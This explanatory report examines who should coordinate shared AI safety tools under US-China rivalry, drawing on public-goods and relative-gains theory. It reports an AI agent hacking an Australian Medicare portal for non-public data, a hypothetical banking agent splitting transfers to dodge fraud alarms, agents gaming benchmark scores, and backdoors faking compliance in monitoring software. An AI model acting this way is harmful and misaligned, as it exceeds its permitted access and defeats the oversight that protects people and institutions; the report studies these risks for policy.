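# Who should coordinate shared AI safety tools when nations compete over AI

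## What shared AI safety tools are and what coordinating them involves

People who build, test or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) use many of the same safety tools, such as programs that run tests on a model, filters that catch harmful text, sets of test questions, and written instructions for carrying out a test properly. Shared safety tooling means software, test sets, models and written methods of this sort that their makers intend for many organisations, not just their own. The potential users are the whole AI ecosystem, meaning everyone who builds, adapts, hosts, tests, regulates or uses AI systems, in all countries.

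No single body decides which of these tools get built, who pays for them and who may use them. It is an open question which body should direct the pooled money and labour so that the tools serve the whole ecosystem. Rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China, makes the choice harder because several bodies with the skill to run a shared project are part of one of the rival governments or have to obey its laws.

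### Four kinds of tool

An evaluation framework is software for building and running tests of AI models. Inspect, a widely used example, comes from the UK AI Security Institute, one of several AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. According to the institute's *Inspect* documentation, a user builds a test from three parts. A dataset holds the prompts, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. A solver gets the model to respond. The simplest solver passes the prompt along, while more complex ones let the model use tools or criticise its first draft. A scorer marks the result, either by comparing text or by asking another model to grade it. One sample test tells short stories about people who move objects between rooms and asks where a character will look for them. The user can run it on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral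 by changing one name in the command, and then read a log of each answer.

The institute made Inspect open source in May 2024. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, said he hoped it could be "a building block" for other institutes, research organisations and academia. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, suggests this has largely happened. More than 240 people had contributed code, and a companion library offered over 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR, another evaluator, built its testing platform on top of it. The institute also concedes that testers need more than a framework. Teams need a safe place to run untrusted code,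 a way to audit their calls to model providers, and enough computing power, and most of them build all this from scratch.

A content classifier is a model that labels what a user types or what an AI system writes in reply. A developer can use it to check a chatbot's inputs, its outputs, or both, and block text labelled unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025) released one, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, that covers 119 languages and dialects and has a licence that lets anyone use it. It labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the developer chooses whether to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Switching the largest version from strict to loose raised its F1 score on a test set from OpenAI from 68.8 to 81.3, but lowered it on one from the chip company NVIDIA from 91.4 to 76.0. (F1 runs to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.)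 The likeliest explanation is that the makers of the two test sets set different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

So a Chinese company measured its filter against American test sets. An American company has also used Chinese models to train a filter. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA filter built on a Google model and trained partly on reasoning text generated by Alibaba's Qwen models.

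A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. A developer can run a model through such a benchmark before release, and an outside tester can repeat the run to check the developer's claim. Benchmarks become less reliable once their questions circulate, because the questions can end up in a model's training data. The model's score then rises without any change in how it behaves with real users.

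The last kind of tool is a testing protocol, a document that sets out the steps an evaluator should follow so that two evaluators who test the same model can compare their results. A recent example is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, joins institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its members include the United States but not China. An evaluator who follows the protocol first writes down the purpose of the test and the exact ability it should measure, then picks benchmarks that fit. The evaluator next splits the questions, using a handful for exploring and roughly 70 to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and leaving the remaining 20 to 30% untouched until the final run.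 The Network considers tuning on the same questions used for the reported results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. Under the protocol, evaluators also keep full logs, check any automatic grader against human judgement, and look for cheating, such as a model looking up the answers online.

### What open developers lack

The supply of such tools has gaps, and the fullest account of those gaps comes from people who work with open models, which anyone can download and adapt. On 19 November 2024, the software foundation Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 of these people together in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. François, Péran and colleagues published the proceedings in June 2025 as *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually build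 some safety filters into the service, but developers who download an open model have to find and fit their own, from tools that often duplicate one another or don't work together. The Convening made "ecosystem-wide safety infrastructure" one of its five research priorities.

The gaps it listed are specific:

- **Languages and media.** Of the 20 content filters that François and colleagues compared, 13 handled English only, and just one accepted images. Benchmarks for other languages and for mixed media were scarce.
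- **Child safety.** Developers had no open benchmark for it. The available filters mostly recognised known abuse images and missed new or synthetic ones.
- **Agents.** Defences were weak for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering, both against instructions hidden in what an agent reads and against harmful chains of harmless-looking steps.
- **Monitoring.** Few tools existed for watching a model's safety once it was in use.
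- **Common categories.** Dataset makers each defined harm their own way, so anyone who wanted to combine two datasets had to relabel them, at some cost.
- **Guidance and participation.** Developers lacked a practical manual for choosing and fitting filters, and the communities that AI harms most had little say in the design of tools.

Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, a summary of the discussions, adds high deployment costs and a shortage of expertise. It also mentions a proposal for a central hub for open resources, best practices and metrics.

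This is the judgement of a group of committed people rather than a survey, and Mozilla's list of participants names nobody from an organisation in mainland China. Events since then support part of it. The language and media gaps have narrowed quickly. Alibaba's classifier came out in 2025, followed by *Bielik Guard* (2026), a set of filters for Polish, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which covers text, images, video and audio. The problem of categories remains. Singh and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the field still had no common standard for types of harm. A team with enough money can add a language on its own, but a common standard requires other teams to adopt the same definitions.

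### The five jobs of a coordinator

A coordinator is a body that does one or more of five jobs for shared tools: setting priorities, raising money, building and maintaining the tools, deciding who gets access, and vouching for quality. François and colleagues describe a banking agent with three seemingly harmless powers: it can view balances, save payment templates and set up automatic payment rules. The agent schedules three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning instead of one $30,000 transfer that would trigger an alarm. A hypothetical test suite that checks whether agents will do this kind of thing shows what each of the five jobs involves.

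*Setting priorities.* Someone must first decide that the suite should be funded ahead of, say, the missing child-safety benchmark, and then choose which languages and whose banking rules it covers. These decisions depend heavily on who takes part. François and colleagues acknowledge that existing lists of AI risks probably over-represent developers' views.

Coordinating the suite includes raising money for people who understand bank fraud, trained reviewers to label the results, and computing time to run the agents. Labelling alone is expensive because safety data requires specialised judgement that ordinary language data does not. Pooled funds exist for related work. The Alignment Project, a coalition that funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had reached £27 million and was supporting 60 projects by February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

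Engineers build a test suite by writing tasks, quite possibly in Inspect, and then have to keep repairing them. Agents find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, and models improve until they all pass and the suite can no longer be used to compare them. Inspect gives an idea of the upkeep involved. Its package listing, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), shows a release from May 2026, two years after the launch, and still marks the software as a beta version. A grant that covers only the first version of a suite therefore pays for something that won't stay useful for long.

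*Deciding access.* Publishing the tasks lets developers train on them and fraudsters study them, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from checking the suite's quality. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian AI Safety Institute's case for being open about an evaluation's aims and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and techniques for breaking safeguards, which it calls "selective disclosure". For the banking suite, this might mean publishing the code and a few sample tasks and leaving the rest with a trusted holder, who would have to decide whether a developer in Hangzhou or a regulator in Brasília may use them.

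*Vouching for quality.* A bank that sees an agent's good score wants to know that the agent is safe with money, so somebody has to check that the suite measures what it is supposed to measure. Being listed in a catalogue doesn't prove that. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but François and colleagues cite World Privacy Forum research that found many of the listed tools relied on faulty or discredited measures of qualities such as fairness.

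### Parallel work and joint work

Some of these jobs require the parties to work together, while others only require them to agree. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, call the first arrangement collaboration and the second coordination, and use cooperation for both. In coordination, the parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on common goals, then pursue them independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed common aims for AI without starting any joint activity. In collaboration, the parties pursue a shared goal jointly, as the British and American institutes did when they tested models together. Bucknall and colleagues note that usage varies between disciplines, and a coordinator, as defined by the five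 jobs, may organise either type of work.

Applied to the five jobs, the distinction comes out roughly like this:

| Job | Coordination is enough when | Collaboration becomes necessary when |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | the parties agree on a list and each picks items from it | they must rank competing claims on one budget |
| Raising money | each party pays its own teams | the money goes into one pot |
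| Building and maintaining | each party builds its own version to a common specification | everyone depends on one code base |
| Deciding access | the tool is public under an open licence | somebody holds secret test items and lends them out |
| Vouching for quality | each party tests alone, by the same protocol, and publishes | the parties run a test together |

Countries can therefore set priorities and vouch for quality largely through coordination, and they can fund tools through either coordination or collaboration. Building and maintaining a single tool and controlling secret test items require collaboration. Rivals find collaboration harder because it gives each side's engineers a closer view of what the other side has. Bucknall and colleagues accordingly rate shared protocols as an easier area for rivals than shared infrastructure or evaluations.

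For software, at least, states can avoid this difficulty if one builds a tool alone and lets the others adopt it. The Network used Inspect and Moonshot, a similar platform from Singapore, in a pilot testing exercise, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that neither tool came out of international cooperation. The adopters avoid a negotiation, but they leave the tool's priorities and upkeep to the government that owns the project. Allies may accept this more readily than rivals.

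### Why governments compete over AI

Strategic competition is rivalry in which states treat a lead in AI as a source of military, economic or political power over one another. States that see AI this way count a rival's progress as a loss even when it harms nobody directly, and they need a special reason to help the rival. In September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump wrote on social media, "We are leading China, and all others"; he has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins". The same week, China's Foreign Ministry answered an American executive's call to slow Chinese AI by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes both statements. Neither concerns test suites, and the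 two countries may largely agree that better tests are needed. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a growing consensus across jurisdictions that current evaluations fall short. But competition also extends to evaluation methods, even though these are the least sensitive kind of shared tool and even when the governments discussing them are friendly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American member of the Network, said in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions of how to evaluate AI, according to NIST (2026), its parent agency.

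## Why parties that would all gain may still not contribute

Safety tools would be in short supply even if all governments trusted each other. An open-source test suite is close to a public good, because one party can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Developers can use the suite without helping to pay for it, so they have a reason to let others pay. A government may also refuse to fund a tool that helps a rival more than it helps itself.

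### A tool worth more than it costs

The economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1954 how to tell whether a public good is worth having. A loaf of bread feeds one household, which compares the price with the loaf's value to that household. Everyone who uses a public good shares the same unit, so it is worth having if its total value to all of them exceeds its cost. Samuelson also explained that this comparison won't happen in a market, because each user does best by understating how much they want the good and letting the others pay.

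Suppose a test suite costs 12 to build and is worth 4 to each of five developers. (The numbers here and in later examples are illustrative.) The suite is worth building because its total value is 20, but a developer who builds it alone pays 12 for something worth 4 and loses 8. If all five split the cost equally, each pays 2.4 and gains 1.6. But if one developer stays out and the other four pay 3 each, the one who stays out gains the full 4. Using a shared good without helping to pay for it is called free riding.

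In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that groups with a common interest often fail to act on it for this reason, and that large groups fail more often than small ones. One exception is when a single member wants the good enough to pay for all of it. If one developer valued the suite at 13 instead of 4, it would build the suite alone and gain 1, while the other four would use it free.

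But the developer with the value of 13 builds the suite for its own needs. Suppose adding a second language would cost another 3 and be worth 1 to each of the five developers. The addition would be worth 5 in total but only 1 to the builder, so the builder leaves it out. This may partly explain why most of the content filters that François and colleagues compared handled only English, though English training data is also easier to find. Companies that fund a safety tool by themselves are often in this developer's position.

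Without such a member, the developers need an agreement, and between countries no court can enforce one. *A Theory of International Co-operation* formally proves Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. Suppose four of the five developers agree to pay 3 each, so that each gains 1. If one of them quits, the remaining three would have to pay 4 each for something worth 4, so they drop the project and the quitter loses its gain of 1. None of the four therefore wants to leave, and the fifth developer has no reason to join. But each of the five would rather be the one that doesn't pay, so they may wait a long time for one another to commit.

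How many countries count as a "small" group depends on the problem. In the proof, three can be too many for some problems and 200 is still small for others, but cooperation among 200 holds only when there is little to gain from it. This is a problem for goods that improve with every contribution. A tool with a fixed cost is easier to supply because a few payers can fund it for the whole world.

A binding contract might not solve the problem either. In the model in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001), everyone has complete information and can sign binding agreements, yet full cooperation comes about only in some cases. A contract binds only those who sign it, and a party may prefer not to sign if it expects the others to go ahead anyway.

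Charging for access can also prevent free riding, if the builder runs the tests itself or keeps the questions secret. But a developer that can't afford the fee then goes without, even though letting it use the software would cost nobody anything. Test questions are a partial exception, because each extra user who sees them may make them slightly less useful to the others.

The value developers place on the test suite also leaves out its effects on other people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which computing power steadily lowers the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. As the gap between the two costs grows, deploying AI agents that nobody has properly checked becomes rational for firms, which keep the profits while other people bear much of the risk. If each developer's use of the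 test suite also spared outsiders harm worth 2, the suite would be worth 30 rather than 20, and the developers would ignore the extra 10 when deciding what to pay. Catalini and colleagues recommend that governments treat the infrastructure for checking AI as a public good. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how large the neglected harm is.

### What each party's effort adds

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the level of a public good can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, the largest effort or the smallest. If three parties put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the level is 16, 9 or 2 respectively. When only the largest effort counts, the other two parties have wasted their work. Hirshleifer's example of a good that depends on the smallest effort was a sea wall around a low-lying island. Each family builds its own stretch, and the flood comes in over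 the lowest one.

Only the best effort matters in building a test suite, because once a strong suite exists, weaker ones that cover the same ground add little. That is probably why Apollo Research could drop its own framework for Inspect. Hirshleifer found that voluntary supply falls especially short for such goods, because everyone except the likeliest builder has a reason to do nothing. Relying on one builder also means that every user inherits its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that people who use AI to check AI can gain false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. An automatic grader in a suite that everyone uses could spread one blind spot widely.

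Upkeep is closer to a sum of efforts. People who label examples in another language, repair a broken task or report a bug each improve the suite a little, much as Inspect's many contributors have done. Because one missing contributor makes little difference, each can easily decide to free ride on the others' work.

The protection gained from everyone using the suite depends on whoever makes the least effort. If four developers test their agents carefully and the fifth doesn't, the fifth developer's agent can still damage the computer systems of people who never bought it. Similarly, if five organisations hold copies of secret test questions, the questions are only as safe as the most careless organisation keeps them. The comparison with a sea wall, which protects only as well as its lowest section, somewhat exaggerates the problem for accidents. A careless developer can do much less damage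 with a weak model than with a frontier one, so the risk depends mostly on the least careful party among those with powerful systems.

Free riding is less of a problem when the result depends on the weakest effort, because a party that does less also lowers the result for itself. But some parties lack the resources to do enough, or value the result less. The better-off parties may then gain by paying for the others to catch up. This is ordinary aid between friendly countries, but between rivals it means that a government spends money to improve its competitor's AI.

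### When a rival's gain counts against one's own

Political scientists call the amount a state gains compared with its rival its relative gain. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) put relative gains at the centre of the theory of cooperation. States have no higher authority to enforce promises or protect them, so they depend on their own strength, which is measured against that of other states. Grieco concluded that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners gain more, even when it would gain a lot itself. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of the same school quoted in Open University teaching material, similarly argued that each side holds back as long as it fears what the other will do with its increased capabilities.

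Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what the state gains from cooperating, W is what its partner gains, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that gap, and the state cooperates if U is above zero. Grieco held that k is greater than zero even between allies. It should be larger between rivals.

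Take two states, A and B, that could pay for a safety tool together. After costs, A would gain 4 and B would gain 10, a gap of 6. For A, U is 4 − 6k, so A cooperates only if k is below 2/3. Suppose the tool also prevents accidents with B's AI that would have cost A 3. A's gain rises to 7, the gap shrinks to 3, and U becomes 7 − 3k, so A cooperates as long as k is below 7/3. The limit is three and a half times as high because avoided harm both adds to A's gain and narrows the gap. If the avoided harm reached 6, there would be no gap, and A would cooperate at any value of k.

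The limit on k is lower if each party's accidents also harm the other. When the tool also spares B harm worth 3 from A's accidents, B gains 13, the gap is 6 again, and the limit on k is 7/6, which is still well above 2/3.

Rivalry can also undermine Olson's exception, in which one party wants a tool enough to build it alone. Suppose the developer with a value of 13 is a state, and its only rival would gain 4 from a free copy. If the state publishes the tool, it gains 1 and its rival gains 4, so U is 1 − 3k. If it keeps the tool secret, it still gains 1 but its rival gains nothing, so U is 1 + k. Secrecy is therefore better for any k above zero. Publishing can be better only if the rival's use of the tool makes the builder safer. If the harm avoided is worth 2 to the builder, U from publishing rises to 3 − k, which is more than 1 + k when k is below 1.

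Britain did publish Inspect, and Alibaba and NVIDIA released their content filters publicly. Either k is low for tools like these or the builders get something else from publishing them, such as influence or customers. The filters come from companies, so they are weaker evidence of how governments would behave.

In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) found that Grieco's formula permits many deals that his verbal rule forbids. In Lieshout's example, a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gains more. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state cooperates.

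Lieshout also objected that Grieco overlooks what happens if there is no deal. A state may dislike an ally gaining more from an alliance but join anyway because the alternative is defeat by a common enemy. In the example, avoiding the harm of 3 is a similar reason to cooperate, on a smaller scale. Both objections make cooperation on safety look more feasible than Grieco's summary suggests, though neither helps to measure k.

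### How many rivals, and what they can do with a gain

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains matter a great deal when there are only two states but much less when there are more. If state A refuses to work with state B, it falls behind other states that do. If it accepts, it may fall behind B but move ahead of every state outside the deal.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose A has four rivals, B, C, D and E, and compares itself with their average. If only A and B share the tool, A gains 4 while its rivals gain 2.5 on average, so concern for relative gains becomes a reason for A to cooperate.

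This works because the outsiders get nothing, which isn't true of a public good. Suppose that A and B publish the tool and that C, D and E each gain 5 from it without contributing. The average rival then gains 6.25, and A cooperates only if k is below about 1.8. This condition is stricter than in the closed deal but looser than the 2/3 limit that applied when B was A's only rival. A project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, goes further and claims that Snidal's conclusions are wrong for public goods with many states. That claim relies on the applicant's own master's dissertation, so it is weak evidence by itself. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) also disputes Snidal's result, arguing that it depends on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions.

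How well Snidal's argument applies to AI depends a lot on whom a government compares itself with. It fits the members of the Network of AI safety institutes fairly well, because they have many partners and would lose by being left out. The American and Chinese governments, however, seem to watch each other much more closely than they watch anyone else. If A gives nearly all the weight to B, adding C, D and E changes little and the limit drops back towards 2/3.

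Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained the dispute by the conditions under which states act, whereas most other scholars had explained it by what states want, with some caring about their own gains and others about how those gains compare with a rival's. Even a state that cares only about its own gains has to worry about a rival's if the rival can use them to attack. Cooperation breaks down when war would do little enough damage to be a real option, but the same states can cooperate when war would be too damaging to consider.

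The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) praises this approach and explains what simpler models leave out. In a standard repeated game, cooperating leaves a player worse off at first but better off in the long run. Such a game can't represent a player that turns an early gain into power over the other, so it doesn't address the worry that this will happen.

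In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) modelled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by arming less, but the danger of war limits how much less. When a state arms to deter an attack, peace becomes less valuable to it because it has to pay for the arms. That makes the other side less secure and encourages it to arm too. Even with this limit, states should easily be able to cooperate on a safety tool with no military use, but they might not be able to cooperate on one that armies want.

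Some shared tools pass Powell's test easily. RealityTest is a benchmark that checks whether a chatbot admits to being an AI, and it is difficult to see how either government could turn it into force. A suite that measures whether agents reliably follow orders passes less easily, because an army that wants agents to run its supply lines or cyber operations needs to know this just as a bank does.

War between the United States and China would also be very destructive, because both have nuclear weapons, and on Powell's account this should leave a good deal of room for cooperation. AI could reduce that room by weakening nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes several ways this might happen. Better intelligence analysis could reveal where missiles and submarines are, autonomous weapons could knock out command systems, and faster military decisions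 would leave less time to correct an error. If a government came to believe that it could strike first and survive, Powell's condition for cooperation to break down would be much closer to being met.

### The argument over racing

*Against racing to AGI* is mainly about the view that a state should try to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI as AI that can pursue complex goals by itself and is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. People who favour racing usually believe that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would give a state a "decisive strategic advantage" (a lead large enough for world domination), that national security depends on who develops it first, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. A government that accepts all this will be reluctant to slow down for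 safety or to help its rival with anything.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two states. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing would assign, then revise them twice. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Payoff to one state when... | View in favour of racing | With catastrophic risks added | With a decisive advantage in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
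| both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| it races and the other holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| it holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the original game, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The first revision lowers the payoff when both race, because states in a hurry give up safety for speed. The second lowers the payoff for racing alone, because a state might need a very long lead to dominate others, and long leads are hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model, train their own systems on its answers, or sabotage the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and only level five would stop a determined effort by a major state.

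They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, but in the last column racing still never does worse than restraint. If the other state holds back, racing and restraint both yield 3. If the other state races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. Even a slight suspicion that the rival will race would therefore be enough to make racing the better choice.

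The case for restraint also needs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that a state's racing makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose, for illustration, that B is certain to race if A does. A then gets 1 by racing and 3 if both hold back, so restraint is better for A as long as the chance that B races anyway is below two thirds. On this reading, the argument is mostly about how rivals respond to each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in 2025 that governments were investing fairly little in frontier AI and that the available evidence didn't show China racing to AGI. President Trump has since said repeatedly that the leading nation "wins", which makes mutual restraint harder to count on, even if it proves little about what China is doing.

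Racing makes shared tools less valuable because developers can do less with a test result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their most capable system stays within the range they know how to handle. Developers use tests to learn when they are about to leave that range, but this knowledge has little value if competition prevents them from stopping. In the example of the five developers, if racing cut the suite's value to each of them from 4 to 2, its total value would be 10, and a suite that costs 12 would no longer be worth building even for the group.

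People who favour racing can argue that faster progress might bring better safety tools sooner, because safety research needs powerful models, both to study and to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of models. AI systems that do much of the safety research could make up some of the lost time, but racing developers would be tempted to use them for capabilities research instead, which seems to strengthen the reply.

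### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

The example of A and B assumes that an AI failure in one country can hurt people in another. In 2026 an internal agent at OpenAI, an American company, broke into an Australian government website. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports that it retrieved both kinds of file.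 *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but the company didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff found it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email was sent, three months after the breach.

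The direct damage appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data, or kept its access. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and described incidents like this as "an emerging global challenge". The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for an Australian AI safety law in 2027.

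So a failure can cross a border before a product goes on sale. The agent was part of OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, so Australian rules about which AI products companies may sell would probably not have stopped it. It used an ordinary internet connection, as agents from any country can. But Australia and the United States are allies, and one breach with little direct damage doesn't establish that accidents with Chinese AI will seriously harm Americans, or the reverse. It is reasonable to give A some avoided harm in the calculation, but nobody knows whether it should be 3 or 0.3. At 0.3, the limit on k would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.75.

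The breach is also a reason not to expect too much from new tools. OpenAI already had safeguards for its public models and ran this agent without them. The failure was in using safeguards, which depends on the weakest effort, rather than in inventing them. Safety software cannot address some dangers at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI, including misuse by whoever controls it and a war to stop a rival from getting it first. They think that solving the technical problem of making AI behave as intended would by itself remove only one of these, a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals.

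### A safer rival may be a faster one

A government might accept that foreign AI accidents are a danger and still hesitate to help prevent them. Banks, hospitals and armies hold back from AI they can't trust, so a tool that makes a rival's AI safer may also let the rival use it sooner. Catalini and colleagues give this worry some indirect support. They describe checking as a "primary production technology" for companies and expect the advantage to go to those that can vouch for what their agents do. The same reasoning could apply to national economies. In this case, the rival's system may be no more capable than before, but the rival has more confidence in using it. That differs from capability spillover, in which safety work itself makes an AI system more powerful or useful.

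In the example with an avoided harm of 3, A gained 7 and B gained 10, and A cooperated if k was below 7/3. If faster use of AI is worth another 5 to B, the gap grows to 8 and the limit falls to 7/8. If B then uses AI in so many more places that it has as many accidents as before, A also loses the benefit of 3 from avoided harm. A's gain falls to 4, the gap grows to 11, and the limit falls to 4/11, roughly half of the original 2/3.

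But A can use the tool as well. If it gains 5 from faster use on top of the avoided harm, A gains 12 against B's 15, and the limit rises to 4. The outcome depends on which state has more AI that will go unused until it is shown to be safe. A state whose companies have strong models and cautious customers might gain more from a shared tool than its rival does. Concern for relative gains would then favour sharing it. The outcome also depends on the tool. A test that shows whether an agent breaks into outside computer systems protects foreigners directly, whereas a certificate that reassures a bank's lawyers mostly speeds up sales.

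## What a shared safety tool can give away to a rival

Even a government that wants its rival's AI to be safer has to consider what sharing a particular tool would give away. Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of working with a rival on AI safety, though they don't claim the list is complete. The work may advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than the government itself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. The size of each risk depends heavily on the tool, and sometimes on which part of it the government shares.

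### A safety method that also improves the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is Bucknall and colleagues' example of a safety method that also improves performance. Developers use it to make a model behave as people want. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every answer a score, r, so that for two answers A and B:

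P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score highly.

RLHF trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, and nothing in its formula refers to safety. The same method teaches a model to refuse if people prefer a refusal to instructions for a crime, and to write working code if they prefer that to broken code. This capability spillover is hard to prevent by agreement, because a country that receives RLHF software to make its models safer can also make them more useful just by asking for different comparisons.

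Researchers can partly separate the two effects. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Their work also shows that Chinese researchers have known the method for years, so an American who shared it today would give away very little. The risk lies in sharing the next comparable method while only one side has it.

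Spillover can worry a government even when no country catches up with another. If a method makes every country's AI more dangerous, a government may have reason not to develop it even alone. Fear of losing a lead is a different concern, which arises only when the government shares the method.

### Tests, secrets and backdoors

A test suite can help a rival catch up. Evaluators use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance. One well-known technique, telling the model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions, so a technique useful for testing also improved the product. If one country's evaluators know better techniques than the other's, sharing a suite that contains them helps the country that is behind. Even without them, a precise measure of a dangerous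 ability gives a developer who wants that ability a target to aim for.

Some tests themselves rely on sensitive information. A realistic test of how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to a government's networks requires detailed knowledge of those networks, so a foreign partner who helps build the test may learn where they are weak. Tests about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons also draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard. Tests of whether a model produces false or biased statements don't require such secrets.

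The risk of deliberate harm is clearest in jointly built software. If a monitoring program ran in both countries' data centres to confirm that each side was keeping an agreement, an engineer could hide a backdoor in it that lets one side fake compliance. A shared computing cluster carries a simpler risk, since a partner could use it for harmful projects. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification software in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. This probably works better for a popular tool like Inspect, which has hundreds of contributors, than for a specialised one whose code few people have reason to read.

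### Which research areas carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against the four risks:

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
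| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that protocols and research on verification mechanisms suit rivals best, but they don't advise against the other two. They base the ratings on argument rather than measurement.

A verification mechanism is a technical procedure for confirming a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it. An evaluator might try to find out what data a model learned from, whereas a verifier checks the developer's claim that it learned from a particular dataset. The parties can limit what the check reveals by choosing the claim beforehand. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors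 whose resolution is fixed in advance. Verification can still leak other information, since an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees how the owner protects the building.

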